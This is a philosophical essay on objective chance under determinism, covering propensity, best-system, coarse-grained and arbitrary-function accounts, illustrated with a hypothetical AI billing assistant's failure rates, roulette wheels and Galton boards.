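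Which probabilities an arrangement has also depends on how people describe it. Suárez distinguishes propensities, probabilities and frequencies. In his view, a propensity fixes which outcomes are possible, a chance function assigns a number to each, and the choice of description depends on what the model is for. One team might record the assistant's replies only as right or wrong, while another also records late replies and refusals. Their chance functions would cover different outcomes even though both teams are describing the same program.

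### Whether propensity claims have content

On the strongest version of the theory, propensities are basic quantities like mass or charge and can't be explained in other terms. Hoefer (2016) argues in *Objective chance* that claims about such quantities lack content. He asks how a world in which a set-up has a 0.4 chance of producing some outcome differs from one in which the chance is 0.55. The difference can't be that the outcome occurs in 40 per cent of cases in one world and 55 per cent in the other, because propensity theorists allow frequencies to depart from chances. They might answer that, in the first world, the outcome would very probably occur in about 40 per cent of cases if someone repeated the set-up often enough, but "very probably" is another claim about chance. Kolmogorov's "practically certain" leads to the same regress.

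Other philosophers have identified chance with a proportion of possible futures. Hoefer, following Bas van Fraassen, objects that only one future actually happens. Even if the assistant fails in one of every 10,000 futures that branch off from the present, that does not explain why it should fail at about that rate in the one that happens.

Propensity theorists can also appeal to the Principal Principle and say that a chance of 0.4 is whatever makes a credence of 0.4 reasonable. Lewis objected that they could posit any "whatnots" they liked, but should not call one of them chance until they had shown that knowing about it could constrain rational credence. Hoefer makes the point by calling the unknown quantity G. Someone who learns only that failure has a G-value of 0.0001 has no reason to expect few failures rather than many.

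Ned Hall replies that guiding credence is part of the concept of chance, and that whether anything in nature fits the concept is a separate question. Hoefer objects that by the same method one could declare it part of the concept of a conscious mind that minds are not physical. Elliott Sober compares chance with mass, which physicists also use without defining it in other terms. Hoefer answers that people can measure mass in several independent ways but measure chance only by counting frequencies.

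Hoefer's objection is weaker against the propensities of software, because nobody has to treat those as basic. Glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together. Similarly, the assistant tends to fail on requests to split a bill because, with its weights, half of all seeds lead to a wrong answer. This claim has a clear meaning, provided that the program draws its seeds evenly. But such a propensity then consists only of the program and the pattern of seeds it draws.

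### Chances as part of the best summary

Lewis proposed that chances summarise what happens, building on his account of the laws of nature. Some true theories of the world's history, including its future, are simple but uninformative, and others record every detail at enormous length. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the true theory that best combines simplicity with strength, or informativeness. A theory that contains probabilities is also judged by its fit, which is how probable it makes the actual history. Chances are the probabilities in the theory that best balances simplicity, strength and fit.

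Schwarz illustrates this with a tiny world of ten coin tosses, with the results 0111000011. Three theories fit this world to different degrees.

| Theory | Probability of the actual sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 has a probability of 1/2 on every toss | 0.001 |
| 1 has a probability of 9/10 on every toss | 0.000006 |
| 1 has a probability of 2/3 right after a 1, and otherwise 1/3 | 0.002 |

The last theory fits best, but only slightly, and it needs an extra rule. A theory with a probability of 1/2 may therefore be the best overall, and if it is, the chance of a 1 is 1/2.

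If the billing assistant serves customers for three months and fails on 312 of 3 million requests, a finite frequentist has to say that its failure probability was 0.000104. A theory with a probability of 0.0001 is simpler, and the record is only about 27 per cent more probable under 0.000104. Other details can be worth including. Separate failure rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.5 for the three kinds of request add only two numbers to the theory, and they make a typical record of failures more probable by a factor with more than 700 digits. The best summary would therefore contain the separate rates, and the overall rate of 0.0001 would follow from them and from how often customers make each kind of request.

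The withdrawn version of the assistant has almost no record to summarise. Lewis discussed a similar case, a heavy element of which only a few atoms ever exist. A simple law covering all atomic nuclei can give these atoms a chance of decay, even if they actually decay at a different rate. If a comparable law related how a model is trained to how often it fails, it would also give the withdrawn version a chance of failure. Without such a law, the best summary may not cover that version, and its chance of failure would then be undefined rather than 0.

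This account makes it easier to see why chances should guide credence, because chances tell us how things tend to turn out. But it ties chances to outcomes more closely than many people expect. In a world with only a thousand coin tosses, of which 517 landed heads, Lewis's account rules out a 0.9 chance of heads, because no good summary of that world would contain that number. Yet it seems that the chance could have been 0.9 and the results a fluke. His account also conflicts with his original Principal Principle. A theory on which the chance of heads is 1/2 gives some probability to ten heads in a row, but it would not be the best summary of a world with only those ten tosses. Lewis called this problem the "Big Bad Bug" before he amended the principle.

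Schwarz accepts that the best-system account conflicts with some intuitions, but holds that it preserves the features of chance that matter to science. He also grants that people value certain kinds of theory partly because of their own interests and limits. He considers best-system chances objective but special only to creatures like us.

### Whether a model version is a stable set-up

Lewis wanted his theories to use the vocabulary of fundamental physics, which has no terms for bills or customers. In Hoefer's more pragmatic version, chances can also summarise patterns that are useful to people but practically impossible to find in a description of particles. He looks for kinds of set-up with many instances and stable frequencies, such as roulette wheels and coin flips, regardless of what happens at the atomic level.

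A model version has a much shorter life than a roulette wheel, and the company may change its instructions, tools or settings many times during that life. But it handles far more trials. A wheel that spins 500 times a day needs more than five years to reach a million spins, while the assistant receives a million requests in a month. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the failures are and how long the arrangement stays the same. The table assumes that p is 0.0001.

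| Time between changes | Requests | Average number of failures | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 33,000 | 3 | 0 to 7 |
| One week | 233,000 | 23 | 14 to 33 |
| One month | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Six months | 6,000,000 | 600 | 551 to 649 |

If requests to split a bill become twice as common, and questions about what a customer owes become correspondingly less common, p rises from 0.0001 to 0.00015. The change would be detectable from a monthly count of about 150 failures, but not from a daily count of 5 instead of 3.

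Propensity theorists and best-system theorists disagree about an assistant that changes every day. A propensity theorist can say that each day's version had an exact failure propensity that nobody could discover. A best-system theorist has little for an exact chance to summarise, because each version's history consists of about 33,000 requests and perhaps three failures. She could treat all the daily versions as one kind of set-up if the failure rate stays about the same across the changes. If it doesn't, she may have to say that failure has no objective probability.

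Vervoort comes to a similar conclusion about systems that people keep changing. Someone can calculate how often a hospital ward has had a given number of patients, but a new vaccine may change that frequency while the data are still coming in. Vervoort calls such figures quasi-probabilities. Managers can use them to plan staffing, but the mathematics of probability does not reliably apply to them. He is more willing to accept probabilities for the weather, because the climate has usually changed slowly enough for frequencies to settle to a useful precision.

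By this standard, the number of updates to the assistant matters less than their effect on failures. A new greeting may leave p unchanged, while one change to the billing database may double it. The company can't be sure which has happened until it counts failures after the change.

The rates for particular requests, r(x), meet the standard more easily than p does. While the company keeps the weights, settings and tools fixed, its engineers can send the bill-splitting request 10,000 times with new seeds and expect between 4,900 and 5,100 failures. They can repeat this whenever they like. Copies of the weights are also exactly alike, unlike any two roulette wheels. But p also depends on the customers, whom the company can't hold fixed. A version can therefore have a stable chance of failing on a particular request without having a stable chance of failing on whatever the public asks next.

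### How best-system chances may survive determinism

Lewis held that chance is incompatible with determinism. But even in a deterministic world, someone who knows the laws can't predict much without an exact description of some earlier state, so adding some probabilities can make a theory far more informative. Barry Loewer and David Albert add probabilities for the possible initial states of the universe. Hoefer's version lets a theory include probabilities directly for set-ups such as coin flips.

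The assistant's weights, requests and seeds may determine all 312 of its failures. A theory that included this information would fit the record perfectly, but it would have to list 3 million requests and their seeds. The three failure rates, with the frequency of each kind of request, summarise the record in a line. A best-system theorist can call these rates chances because they belong to a good summary, whether or not the computer is deterministic.

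Determinism removes best-summary chances when a simple rule can replace them. If a faulty counter made the assistant fail on every 10,000th request, the share of failures would still be 0.0001. But the rule "it fails on every 10,000th request" is short and predicts each failure, so the best summary would contain the rule and no probability. As Schwarz observes, a good theory needs probabilities only when outcomes lack a conspicuous pattern.

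Schwarz reserves the term "fundamental dynamical chance" for the probabilities of later states of the world given an earlier one, and agrees that these exist only if the world is indeterministic. He regards other probabilities in a best system as objective too, whether or not they should be called chances. Schaffer, who requires a chance to follow from the complete history and the laws, would not call the assistant's 0.5 probability of failure a chance. He could still accept that about half of its attempts to split a bill fail, in no obvious pattern, and that this was true before anyone counted.

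## Chance at a coarser level of description

Physicists use probabilities to describe gases even when they treat the motion of every molecule as deterministic. A gas's microstate is the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Its macrostate specifies only large-scale quantities such as temperature and pressure, so countless microstates are compatible with each macrostate. Some philosophers hold that objective chances exist relative to the coarser description even if none exist relative to the finer one. If they are right, the billing assistant could have an objective chance of failing on a request even though its weights, input and seed determine the reply.

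### Probability as a share of microstates

Physicists picture the possible microstates of a system as points in an abstract space, called phase space, in which each macrostate M takes up a region. Let A be the set of microstates from which some event will follow, and let μ be a measure of volume. On the approach that David Albert and Barry Loewer developed, the probability of the event given the macrostate is the share of M's volume that lies in A:

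P(A given M) = μ(A and M) / μ(M)

Suppose a gas fills the left half of a box and someone removes the partition. Nearly all the microstates in M, by volume, lead to the gas spreading through the box, so the probability that it spreads is very close to 1. The tiny remainder would keep it on the left. The gas is in just one of these microstates, and the laws fix what it does next.

Glynn reports that Albert derives statistical mechanics from three postulates: Newton's laws, a uniform probability distribution over the possible initial microstates, and the claim that the universe began in a state of low entropy. Albert then considers only the initial microstates that lead to the present macrostate. The probability of a later event is the fraction of these, by volume, that also lead to the event.

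Loewer argues that this package is a strong candidate for the best summary of the world's history, and that its probabilities are therefore chances. Schaffer proposed a rival summary, which contains the laws and the exact initial state and therefore entails everything that happens. That summary's complexity is hard to judge, and Hoefer has asked whether an exact initial state adds infinite complexity or only one more proposition. Glynn objects that the rival is less informative than it looks. It entails what every particle does, but it gives no rule for a general kind of situation, such as a cross between two pea plants, because each kind corresponds to an enormous list of microstates.

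The formula also applies to the assistant. Let M be the arrival of a request to split a bill, and let the possible seeds correspond to the microstates. Half of the seeds lead to a failure, so if every seed has the same weight, the probability of failure given M is 0.5.

### Why a deterministic theory needs a measure

In *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, Ismael (2011) extends this approach well beyond gases. She writes PrG(A/B) for the general probability that a random pick from the systems in B is in state A or on its way there. Examples include the probability that an emerald is green, or that a baseball breaks a window it hits at 40 miles an hour. General probabilities concern kinds of case, while a single-case probability concerns one event, such as this roll of these dice. Many general probabilities apply to the same roll, including those for fair dice, dice that have just shown a double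 six, and dice thrown by someone with crossed fingers.

Ismael argues that every deterministic theory needs such a measure in practice. Nobody knows the complete state of any real system, so people can use the laws to work out only which futures are possible given what they know. To form an expectation, they must also divide their confidence among those futures. They can't settle how to do this just by dividing it evenly, because a division that is even under one way of grouping the possibilities is uneven under another. The engineer gets a failure probability of 0.167 if she treats the assistant's three kinds of request as equally probable, but 0.0001 if she weights them by how often customers make them.

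Ismael then defines the chance of an event e at a time t:

chance of e at t = PrG(e / all history before t)

She compares chance with invented rivals. "Pance" is based only on the history of Australia before 2001, so anyone guided by it would ignore most of what they know. "Trance" is based on all of history, including the future, so nobody has the information needed to use it. Chance should guide belief because it is based on everything that someone at t could in principle know.

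In a deterministic theory, the complete history before t settles whether e occurs, so this definition yields only 0 and 1. Ismael reserves the word "chance" for quantum probabilities. In her terms, the assistant's 0.5 would be a general probability, PrG(failure / request to split a bill). She regards such probabilities as objective in the sense that they are part of a theory's content and its users may not choose them at will. She leaves open whether philosophers will eventually reduce them to something else, perhaps even an idealised kind of belief.

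A deterministic universe might still contain a single chance event, the one that set its initial state. Scientists' other probabilities would come from conditioning that event's probabilities on later information. This avoids Schaffer's argument that earlier history settles the outcome, because no history precedes that event. It helps less with next month's requests, because once the universe has its initial state, each request has a current chance of 0 or 1, and the assistant's 0.5 is a probability conditional on an incomplete description.

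### Two chances for one pea plant

Glynn thinks that a later event can have a chance between 0 and 1 too. Suppose we cross two pea plants that each carry a dominant and a recessive gene for pea shape, and likewise for pea colour. Mendel's laws give each offspring a 3/16 chance of having round green peas. If the world is Newtonian, the positions and velocities of the particles at the moment of crossing determine whether the offspring will have them. The physical chance is then 0 or 1, so the same outcome seems to have two incompatible chances.

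Glynn removes the conflict by making chance relative to a level of description as well as to a time. Just as one event can have different chances at different times, the plant can have a chance of 0.1875 at the level of genetics and 1 at the level of physics. Glynn accepts Schaffer's requirement that history and the laws entail the chances, but applies it to each level separately. He argues that Mendel's laws are genuine laws because they support predictions and explanations, and because Mendel confirmed them in the ordinary way, by crossing some 29,000 plants.

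A critic can still ask why the genetic figure is a chance rather than a good estimate for people who can't see the particles. Glynn gives one event two probabilities, and the physical one settles what will happen. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, try to separate the levels more sharply by giving each its own histories and events.

### How coarse histories branch

In List and Pivato's model, a history assigns a state to a system at every time. The laws permit only some histories. A history is deterministic if its past at every time has only one permitted continuation. If its past has two or more permitted continuations at some time, the histories branch.

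A map σ then assigns each fine state to a coarse state. Many fine states can share a coarse one, just as many arrangements of molecules count as liquid water. Applying σ at every moment turns a fine history into a coarse history, and one can ask whether the coarse histories branch in the same sense as before.

Coarse histories can branch even when the fine ones don't. In one of List and Pivato's illustrations, five fine histories run through different real numbers, and σ rounds each number to the nearest integer. The rounded histories are identical up to time 9 and then separate. Someone who knew the complete coarse history up to time 9 could not deduce what came next, because the laws permit five continuations.

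List and Pivato conclude that chances between 0 and 1 are coherent at the coarse level. They start from Schaffer's list of conditions that a chance must meet, but replace his condition on causation, which several philosophers have criticised as unclear or implausible. Their replacement, a version of one that Glynn suggested, is that causes tend to raise the chances of their effects. Schaffer's argument shows that if histories never branch, chances between 0 and 1 can't meet the conditions, but nothing prevents them from doing so if histories do branch.

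### A fair coin from a deterministic rule

List and Pivato work through a system whose state s is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the state changes from s to f(s), where

f(s) = 2s if s is at most 1/2, and f(s) = 2 − 2s if s is above 1/2

The map σ labels states up to 1/2 as A and states above 1/2 as B. The table shows the system's states from their starting point, 1/7, and from a nearby one, 0.15.

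| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, starting from 1/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| Label | A | A | B | B | A | B | B |
| State, starting from 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Label | A | A | B | B | A | B | A |

The rule fixes every state from the start. But an observer who saw only the labels would have the same record in both cases, AABBAB, until the seventh step.

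The probabilities come from the lengths of intervals. Starts between 0 and 1/4 produce labels that begin AA, those between 1/4 and 1/2 produce AB, those between 1/2 and 3/4 produce BB, and the rest produce BA. Each further step halves every interval, so after t steps there are 2ᵗ possible sequences of labels, each from an interval of length 1/2ᵗ. The starts that produce AABBAB lie between 9/64 and 10/64. In the lower half of that interval the next label is B, and in the upper half it is A. If probability is proportional to length, then

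P(A next, given AABBAB) = (1/128) / (1/64) = 1/2

The same holds after every other sequence, so the labels behave like the tosses of a fair coin. List and Pivato note that some chances remain for any finite number of labels. With four labels instead of two, for example, each label has two possible successors, each with a probability of 1/2. The rule usually doubles the distance between two nearby states at each step, so a difference of one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole range in about 30 steps.

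When the system starts at 1/7, the labels soon repeat A, B, B forever. Someone who identifies chances with the best summary of what actually happens would record that pattern without probabilities. On List and Pivato's account, the next label can still have a 1/2 chance of being A, because the laws permit other histories with the same past.

Branching alone, however, does not fix the chance at 1/2. List and Pivato acknowledge in a note that their set of coarse histories "admits many other non-degenerate chance structures". For example, each label could be A with a chance of 0.9, independently of the labels before it, and every finite sequence would still have a nonzero chance of occurring, as branching requires. They consider the fair coin more natural because swapping the two labels leaves it unchanged. One example is enough for their aim of proving that some intermediate chances are possible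 at the coarse level.

### A test for ignorance

If every coarse probability counted as a chance, the word would no longer separate chance from ignorance. List and Pivato therefore offer a test that applies at any level. Suppose someone gives an event E a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Let h be the complete history up to now, described at the chosen level. The probability is purely epistemic if

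Pr(E given h) = 0 or 1

Before a gambler throws two dice, the probability of a pair of ones is 1/36, and even a complete record of earlier throws would not change it to 0 or 1. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, an onlooker's probability is still 1/36, but the complete history now includes the result, so this figure is purely epistemic. Weather forecasters deal with both kinds of probability, because they are uncertain about tomorrow's weather and about the present weather between their stations.

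Suppose the company's records contain, for every request so far, the assistant's version, the type of request and whether it failed. An engineer who has not read last night's entries may assign a probability of 0.0001 to a failure on the last request before midnight. That probability is purely epistemic, because the records already settle whether the request failed. The 0.5 probability of failure on the next request to split a bill passes the test, because nothing in the records determines the outcome. A poor estimate of 0.2 would also pass, so passing does not prove that 0.5 is correct.

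The test does not apply directly to her doubt about p, because the value of p is a feature of the chances and not an event in any history. List and Pivato observe that a person's probability for an event usually mixes incomplete information with hypotheses about chances. Her credence of 0.000066 in a failure on the next request is such a mixture.

### The charge of informed ignorance

According to Eagle's *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* (2019), Schaffer grants that such probabilities are well informed and have "scientific credentials", but still classes them as epistemic. The seed determines whether the assistant fails, so someone who gives a probability of 0.5 seems only to be reporting that she has not taken the seed into account.

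List and Pivato reply that people's reasons for using a description are distinct from what is true under it. People may well speak of request types because they can't keep track of seeds, but once they have chosen that description, whether its histories branch is an objective matter. List and Pivato add that a critic who calls every coarse probability epistemic can no longer distinguish the next throw of the dice from the throw already made behind the screen. This second reply is weaker, because the critic can explain the difference without mentioning chance. A glance would remove the uncertainty about the hidden throw, while removing it for the next throw would take a microscopic survey and a vast calculation.

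A further reply to the idea that true chance must exist at the most basic level is that any indeterministic system could be the coarse version of a deterministic one, as List and Pivato prove. They imagine an underlying state that consists of a "book" containing the system's whole history and a "clock" showing the current page. The book never changes and the clock advances predictably, yet anyone who sees only the current page sees an indeterministic process. They also prove that any deterministic system could be the coarse version of an indeterministic one. Nobody can therefore tell from a system's behavior at one level whether the level underneath is deterministic. The constructions are artificial, as List and Pivato acknowledge, and a critic may answer that the underlying level of a computer is known.

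Schaffer also objected that coarse chances would lead people to accept bets that they know will lose. Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, answer with a condition they call Alignment. If P₁ is a coarse chance function, P₂ a finer one, and E₂ the evidence that the finer one takes into account, then

P₁(A given E₂) = P₂(A)

An engineer who knows the seed should condition on it, which changes her credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1. Anyone who knows the finer chance should use it instead of the coarser one, so no one has to accept a bet they know will lose. Handfield and Wilson prove that chance functions at two such levels will require conflicting credences unless they satisfy Alignment.

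### Whether the finer level can be shut out

List and Pivato defend the existence of coarse-level chances by forbidding any mixture of levels. In their model, the coarse events form a separate collection, and the coarse probability function is defined only on them. They argue that asking for the coarse probability of failure given a particular seed is a category mistake, like looking for a word in a dictionary of another language.

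Kinney (2019), in *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation*, rebuts this kind of argument for chances in the special sciences by describing the relation between coarse and fine variables differently. One can coarse-grain an event by replacing it with a larger event that contains it. For example, "a request to split a bill arrives with seed 7" becomes "a request to split a bill arrives", which is a larger set of detailed histories. Both events belong to one collection rather than two separate ones, so the probability of failure given the seed is defined, and in a deterministic program it is 0 or 1.

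List and Pivato concede in a note that their coarse events match a subset of the fine ones exactly. The mathematics therefore allows translation between levels, and their case depends on a rule that someone who describes a system at one level must stay there. They give practical reasons for the rule. A single coarse history may correspond to a set of fine histories so irregular that describing it fully would take as many symbols as there are atoms in the galaxy. The requests that count as asking to split a bill may be nearly as hard to list. But a seed is one short number that an engineer can record and use to rerun the request. Nobody can do this with the molecules of a gas, so excluding seeds from the description is harder to justify.

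### Whether a determined outcome can be open

Eagle thinks that arguments about what is "possible" have reached a stalemate. Both sides agree that an event with some chance must be possible, but each reads "possible" in the sense that suits its conclusion. He offers the incompatibilist a different argument. If an event has a chance between 0 and 1, it is not yet settled whether it will happen. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle every future event. So no future event in such a world has a chance between 0 and 1.

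Moving to a coarser level of description is a less convincing answer here. Eagle accepts that a description can hide that an outcome is settled, but says it can't change whether it is settled. If a request already has a seed that leads to failure, leaving seeds out of the company's records does not make the outcome open.

Compatibilists can instead deny that determinism settles the future. Best-summary theorists hold that the laws depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones. Eagle imagines a deterministic world in which about half of all coin tosses land heads. Midway through its history, there is a small chance that every later toss will land heads. If that happened, the best summary would be different, and so would the laws. On this view, the laws are not yet settled at that point, so they can't settle what comes next, even though they do determine it.

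Only people who already think that laws summarise events can give this reply. Anyone who thinks that laws govern events will say that the laws hold whatever happens. Eagle considers the reply principled but hard to accept, because it denies that determinism settles the future, and few claims in philosophy seem as plausible as that one. He allows that a neutral reader might prefer the incompatibilist's conclusion.

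### How context selects a level

Speakers rarely say which level they have in mind. Handfield and Wilson propose that the conversation selects one for them. In their theory, a chance is the credence that a reasonable person would have on the basis of a certain body of evidence E and the true theory of chance T:

P(A) = Cr(A given E and T)

Lewis put the complete history of the world into the evidence E, and under determinism this makes every chance 0 or 1. Handfield and Wilson put in only what "could be known" by the methods that count as available in the conversation. In poker, the order of the deck fixes who will win before anyone receives a card, yet television broadcasts show each player's chance of winning. The rules forbid looking at the deck, so only the visible cards count as evidence. An honest player can truly say that his chance of winning is one half, while a cheat who has seen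 the deck can truly tell a friend that the honest player has no chance. The two claims are compatible because different evidence is available in each conversation.

A public statement about the assistant's reliability belongs to a conversation in which nobody can find out the seeds in advance, so the chance of failure on a request to split a bill is 0.5. Two engineers investigating a complaint can see the seed, so in their conversation the chance that this request would fail was 0 or 1.

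This brings chance close to credence, since both depend on what people can know. But E contains what anyone could learn by the available methods, so a careless engineer who skips the records does not change the chance. Eagle, who has defended a similar view, points out a weakness in such accounts. Mentioning determinism tends to make it part of the conversation, and a compatibilist of this kind can then no longer speak truly of intermediate chances such as 0.5.

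### The assistant described by version and request type

The invented figures for the assistant yield different chances at different levels.

| What the description includes before the reply | Chance that the next request fails |
|---|---|
| Version | 0.0001 |
| Version and request type | 0, 0.001 or 0.5 |
| Version, exact text and seed | 0 or 1 |

These figures are compatible. Requests to split a bill make up 0.0001 of all requests, and failures on them make up 0.00005 of all requests. Given that the next request is of this type, the version's failure chance of 0.0001 therefore becomes 0.00005 / 0.0001 = 0.5, as Alignment requires. If one team reported 0.0001 for the version and another reported rates by type that averaged 0.001 for the same customers, at least one of them would be wrong, because different levels of description cannot account for that discrepancy.

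List and Pivato's model makes it coherent to say that, at the level of version and request type, the assistant has a 0.5 chance of failing even if the computer is deterministic, but it doesn't imply that the company should use that level. Kinney argues that there is rarely a single right level for explaining something, and that the choice depends on the decision a particular person faces. A manager setting aside money for refunds needs only the chance of failure for the version. To decide whether to send some requests to human staff, she needs the chance for each request type, because those figures show that sending staff one request in 10,000 would halve the number of failures.

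The model alone does not determine the chance that the assistant fails on a given type of request. Suppose a company fixes its assistant's random seed, so that the same text always gets the same reply. The assistant can still succeed or fail on the same type of request, because customers phrase it in different ways. Suppose they use 1,000 phrasings and the assistant fails on 500 of them. If customers use all the phrasings equally often, the chance of failure is 0.5, but if nine in ten customers choose a phrasing on which it fails, the chance is 0.9. The possible coarse histories, in which the assistant either succeeds or fails on that type of request, are the same in both cases, so the company can't work out the chance from them without finding out how people phrase their requests.

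## Chance from how outcomes depend on starting conditions

For some processes, an outcome has about the same probability under almost any weighting of the possible starting conditions, such as random seeds or prompt phrasings. Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré studied such processes in the late nineteenth century, and philosophers now call their approach the method of arbitrary functions. If an assistant's failures work this way, its failure probability hardly depends on details of the weighting that nobody can find out.

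### The roulette wheel

J. Dmitri Gallow sets out the standard example in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*. A roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red and each 10 degrees wide. A fixed pointer rests at the start of a black pocket. A croupier spins the wheel at V degrees per second, and friction takes δ degrees per second off its speed every second. The wheel stops after V/δ seconds and has by then turned V²/2δ degrees. Black wins if

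(V² / 2δ) modulo 20 < 10

where "modulo 20" means the remainder after division by 20.

Let δ be 50. A spin at 600 degrees per second turns the wheel 3,600 degrees, which leaves a remainder of 0, so black wins. A spin at 601 turns it 3,612 degrees, which leaves 12, so red wins. Around these speeds, the winning colour changes with every 0.83 degrees per second of extra speed, a difference far too small for a croupier to control.

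Each range of speeds that leads to black is almost as wide as the neighbouring range that leads to red. If the density of the croupier's speeds varies by at most 4 per cent within such a pair of ranges, black wins between about 49 and 51 per cent of the spins that fall in it. The same holds for every other pair, and so for all the spins together. This result holds for a wide variety of croupier's habits. Even if the speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.83 degrees per second, black's probability is between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, wherever the curve is centred.

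Some spreads of speed break the pattern. A machine whose speeds were centred on the middle of a black range, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, would get black more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Gallow mentions a real machine, built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands with the same face up as it started.

### Microconstancy and macroperiodicity

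In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens calls a process microconstant for an outcome if the same proportion of starting conditions leads to that outcome within every small, but not too small, range. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. For red on the wheel above, it is 1/2, and it would be 1/3 if a third of the pockets were red. A wheel that wobbled as it turned might not be microconstant.

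The other feature is a macroperiodic distribution of starting conditions, meaning one that is roughly flat over each of those small ranges, however much it varies over longer ones. When a process is microconstant and its starting conditions are macroperiodic, the probability of the outcome is close to the strike ratio.

Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf tried to do without the second condition. If the number of pockets grows without limit, or the friction shrinks towards zero, the probability of black approaches 1/2 for any distribution of speeds that has a density. Strevens doubts that this matters to real wheels, since croupiers never spin them at anything like the speeds such limits describe. Gallow adds that a wheel spun at nearly the speed of light would vaporise before it stopped.

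The two conditions also help explain why outcomes can be independent when their causes are not. A tired croupier may spin a little more slowly each time, so that each speed can be predicted well from the last. Strevens shows that the colours are still independent if the pairs of successive speeds are spread smoothly enough. A gambler who knows the last speed to within a few degrees per second cannot use it to predict the next colour.

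### Where the starting distribution comes from

The method converts a distribution of starting conditions into a probability for the outcome. It can't by itself show that chance is compatible with determinism, because an incompatibilist can insist that the only genuine chance distribution puts all its weight on the speed the croupier actually uses, which makes the chance of black 0 or 1. Compatibilists who rely on the method therefore need another account of the starting distribution, and they have offered several.

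For Jacob Rosenthal, the probability that a wheel lands on black is roughly the share of possible starting speeds that lead to black, so it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. But that share depends on the scale used to measure spins. A peculiar scale could stretch the black ranges until they take up 90 per cent of it, and equal weights on that scale would give black a probability of 0.9. Gallow replies that correct physical equations use natural quantities such as speed, which rules out peculiar scales. This reply is convincing for wheels, but it works only where a natural scale exists.

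Strevens and Marshall Abrams use the frequencies of actual starting conditions. According to Strevens's provisional definition, an outcome has probability p if the process is microconstant with strike ratio p and the actual starting conditions in nearly all long series of trials on similar systems are macroperiodic. To check the second requirement for a wheel, one would divide the spin speeds into small equal intervals, count the spins in each, and see whether neighbouring counts are similar.

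Strevens's account differs from finite frequentism in counting starting conditions rather than outcomes. He objects that ordinary frequentism can't separate lawlike patterns from accidents. In one of his imaginary universes, people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red, and by a fluke 90 per cent of the draws are red. In another, 20 of a country's 200 presidents are called James. A simple frequentist assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, yet nobody should expect another 500 draws to yield 90 per cent red balls, or future elections to keep producing Jameses at that rate. Strevens wants a probability to support expectations about further trials. On his definition, even the assistant withdrawn after 10,000 clean tests could have a 0.5 chance of failing on a request to split a bill, provided that half the seeds in every small range lead to failure and that programs of its kind draw their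 seeds smoothly.

Leonard Savage, a statistician who treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief, or credences, observed that people with very different opinions about V may still agree closely about the probability of black, as long as none of them is too sure of the exact speed. Myrvold (2012), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, developed this suggestion into a concept of chance compatible with deterministic laws. He defines an epistemic chance as the probability obtained by applying the true physical laws to a reasonable person's credences about the starting conditions.

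Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, describe an imaginary device that Myrvold uses to show how physical laws can erase disagreement. A ball repeatedly moves vertically from a diagonal line to a parabola, then horizontally back to the diagonal. Every ball in zone B of the path moves to zone A at the next step, so over many steps the ball is not in B more often than in A, even though B is twice as wide. The motion also concentrates balls near the two ends of the path. After only five steps, different opinions about where the ball began lead to almost the same forecast. If the hand that places the ball shakes by a nanometre, an observer who knows this should think A more likely than B after only 32 steps.

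Robertson and Franklin prefer to call the results "objectified credences". They think the word "chance" suggests an explanation of why things happen, while Myrvold explains only why people should expect them to happen. Myrvold is pessimistic about deriving probabilities from the laws without putting in any credences, which he compares to making soup from a stone.

Gallow accepts most of Myrvold's account but finds a gap in it. Someone with good evidence that the next spin will land on black could reasonably concentrate her credence on speeds that lead to black. That changes what she should expect, but surely not the chance. Gallow therefore starts from the credences that would be reasonable without any evidence. A statement of chance then combines a factual claim about how outcomes depend on starting conditions with a claim about what a person without evidence ought to expect. A version of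 the Principal Principle follows, given some modest further assumptions.

It also lets Gallow answer Barry Loewer, who asked what anyone's ignorance could have to do with the behaviour of a gas. For Gallow, the physical process alone explains why a coin lands heads about half the time. The claim about reasonable expectation shows why this explanation is a good one, but plays no part in causing the outcomes. Aidan Lyon concludes instead that the probabilities of deterministic theories are neither chances nor credences but a third kind of probability.

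All these accounts put the probability of black on the roulette wheel at about 1/2. They differ on what makes that figure true, but a casino could set its odds without choosing between them.

### Typical behaviour

In *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, Maudlin thinks the search for the right starting distribution is a mistake. He imagines a planet with deterministic physics where fair dice have lain undisturbed in boxes since the beginning of time. Physics implies nothing about which faces are up. After a violent earthquake shakes the boxes, we should expect each face to show on about a sixth of the dice. The laws and the dice haven't changed, so the expectation must come from the shaking.

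Maudlin illustrates this with a Galton board, an upright board of pins down which a ball bounces, passing each pin on the left or the right. The ball's exact starting position determines its whole path, but on a very long board, almost every starting position leads to a path that goes right about half the time. Maudlin calls a behaviour typical if nearly all starting positions produce it. "Nearly all" requires some way of measuring sets of positions, but any measure with a density gives the same result for an endless board, and any reasonable measure does for a long finite one.

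A statement about typical behaviour has to concern many events. At the eighth pin, neither going right nor going left is typical, so Maudlin assigns no probability to the ball's going right there. He doesn't regard this as a loss, because scientists test probabilities only against long runs. Short runs are a problem too. Suppose "nearly all" means all but one starting position in 100 million. If deflections behave like the tosses of a fair coin, a ball on a board with 20,000 rows typically goes right between about 48 and 52 per cent of the time. On a board with 20 rows, not even a share of 0 or 100 per cent is rare enough to count as atypical.

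The company's manager mostly needs a statement of this kind, because he budgets for a month of failures and does not care which requests fail. But when requests are rare, the forecast is less precise, as it is for a short board. With 100 requests to split a bill in a month and a new seed for each, Maudlin's strict standard would support only the forecast that between about 20 and 80 will fail.

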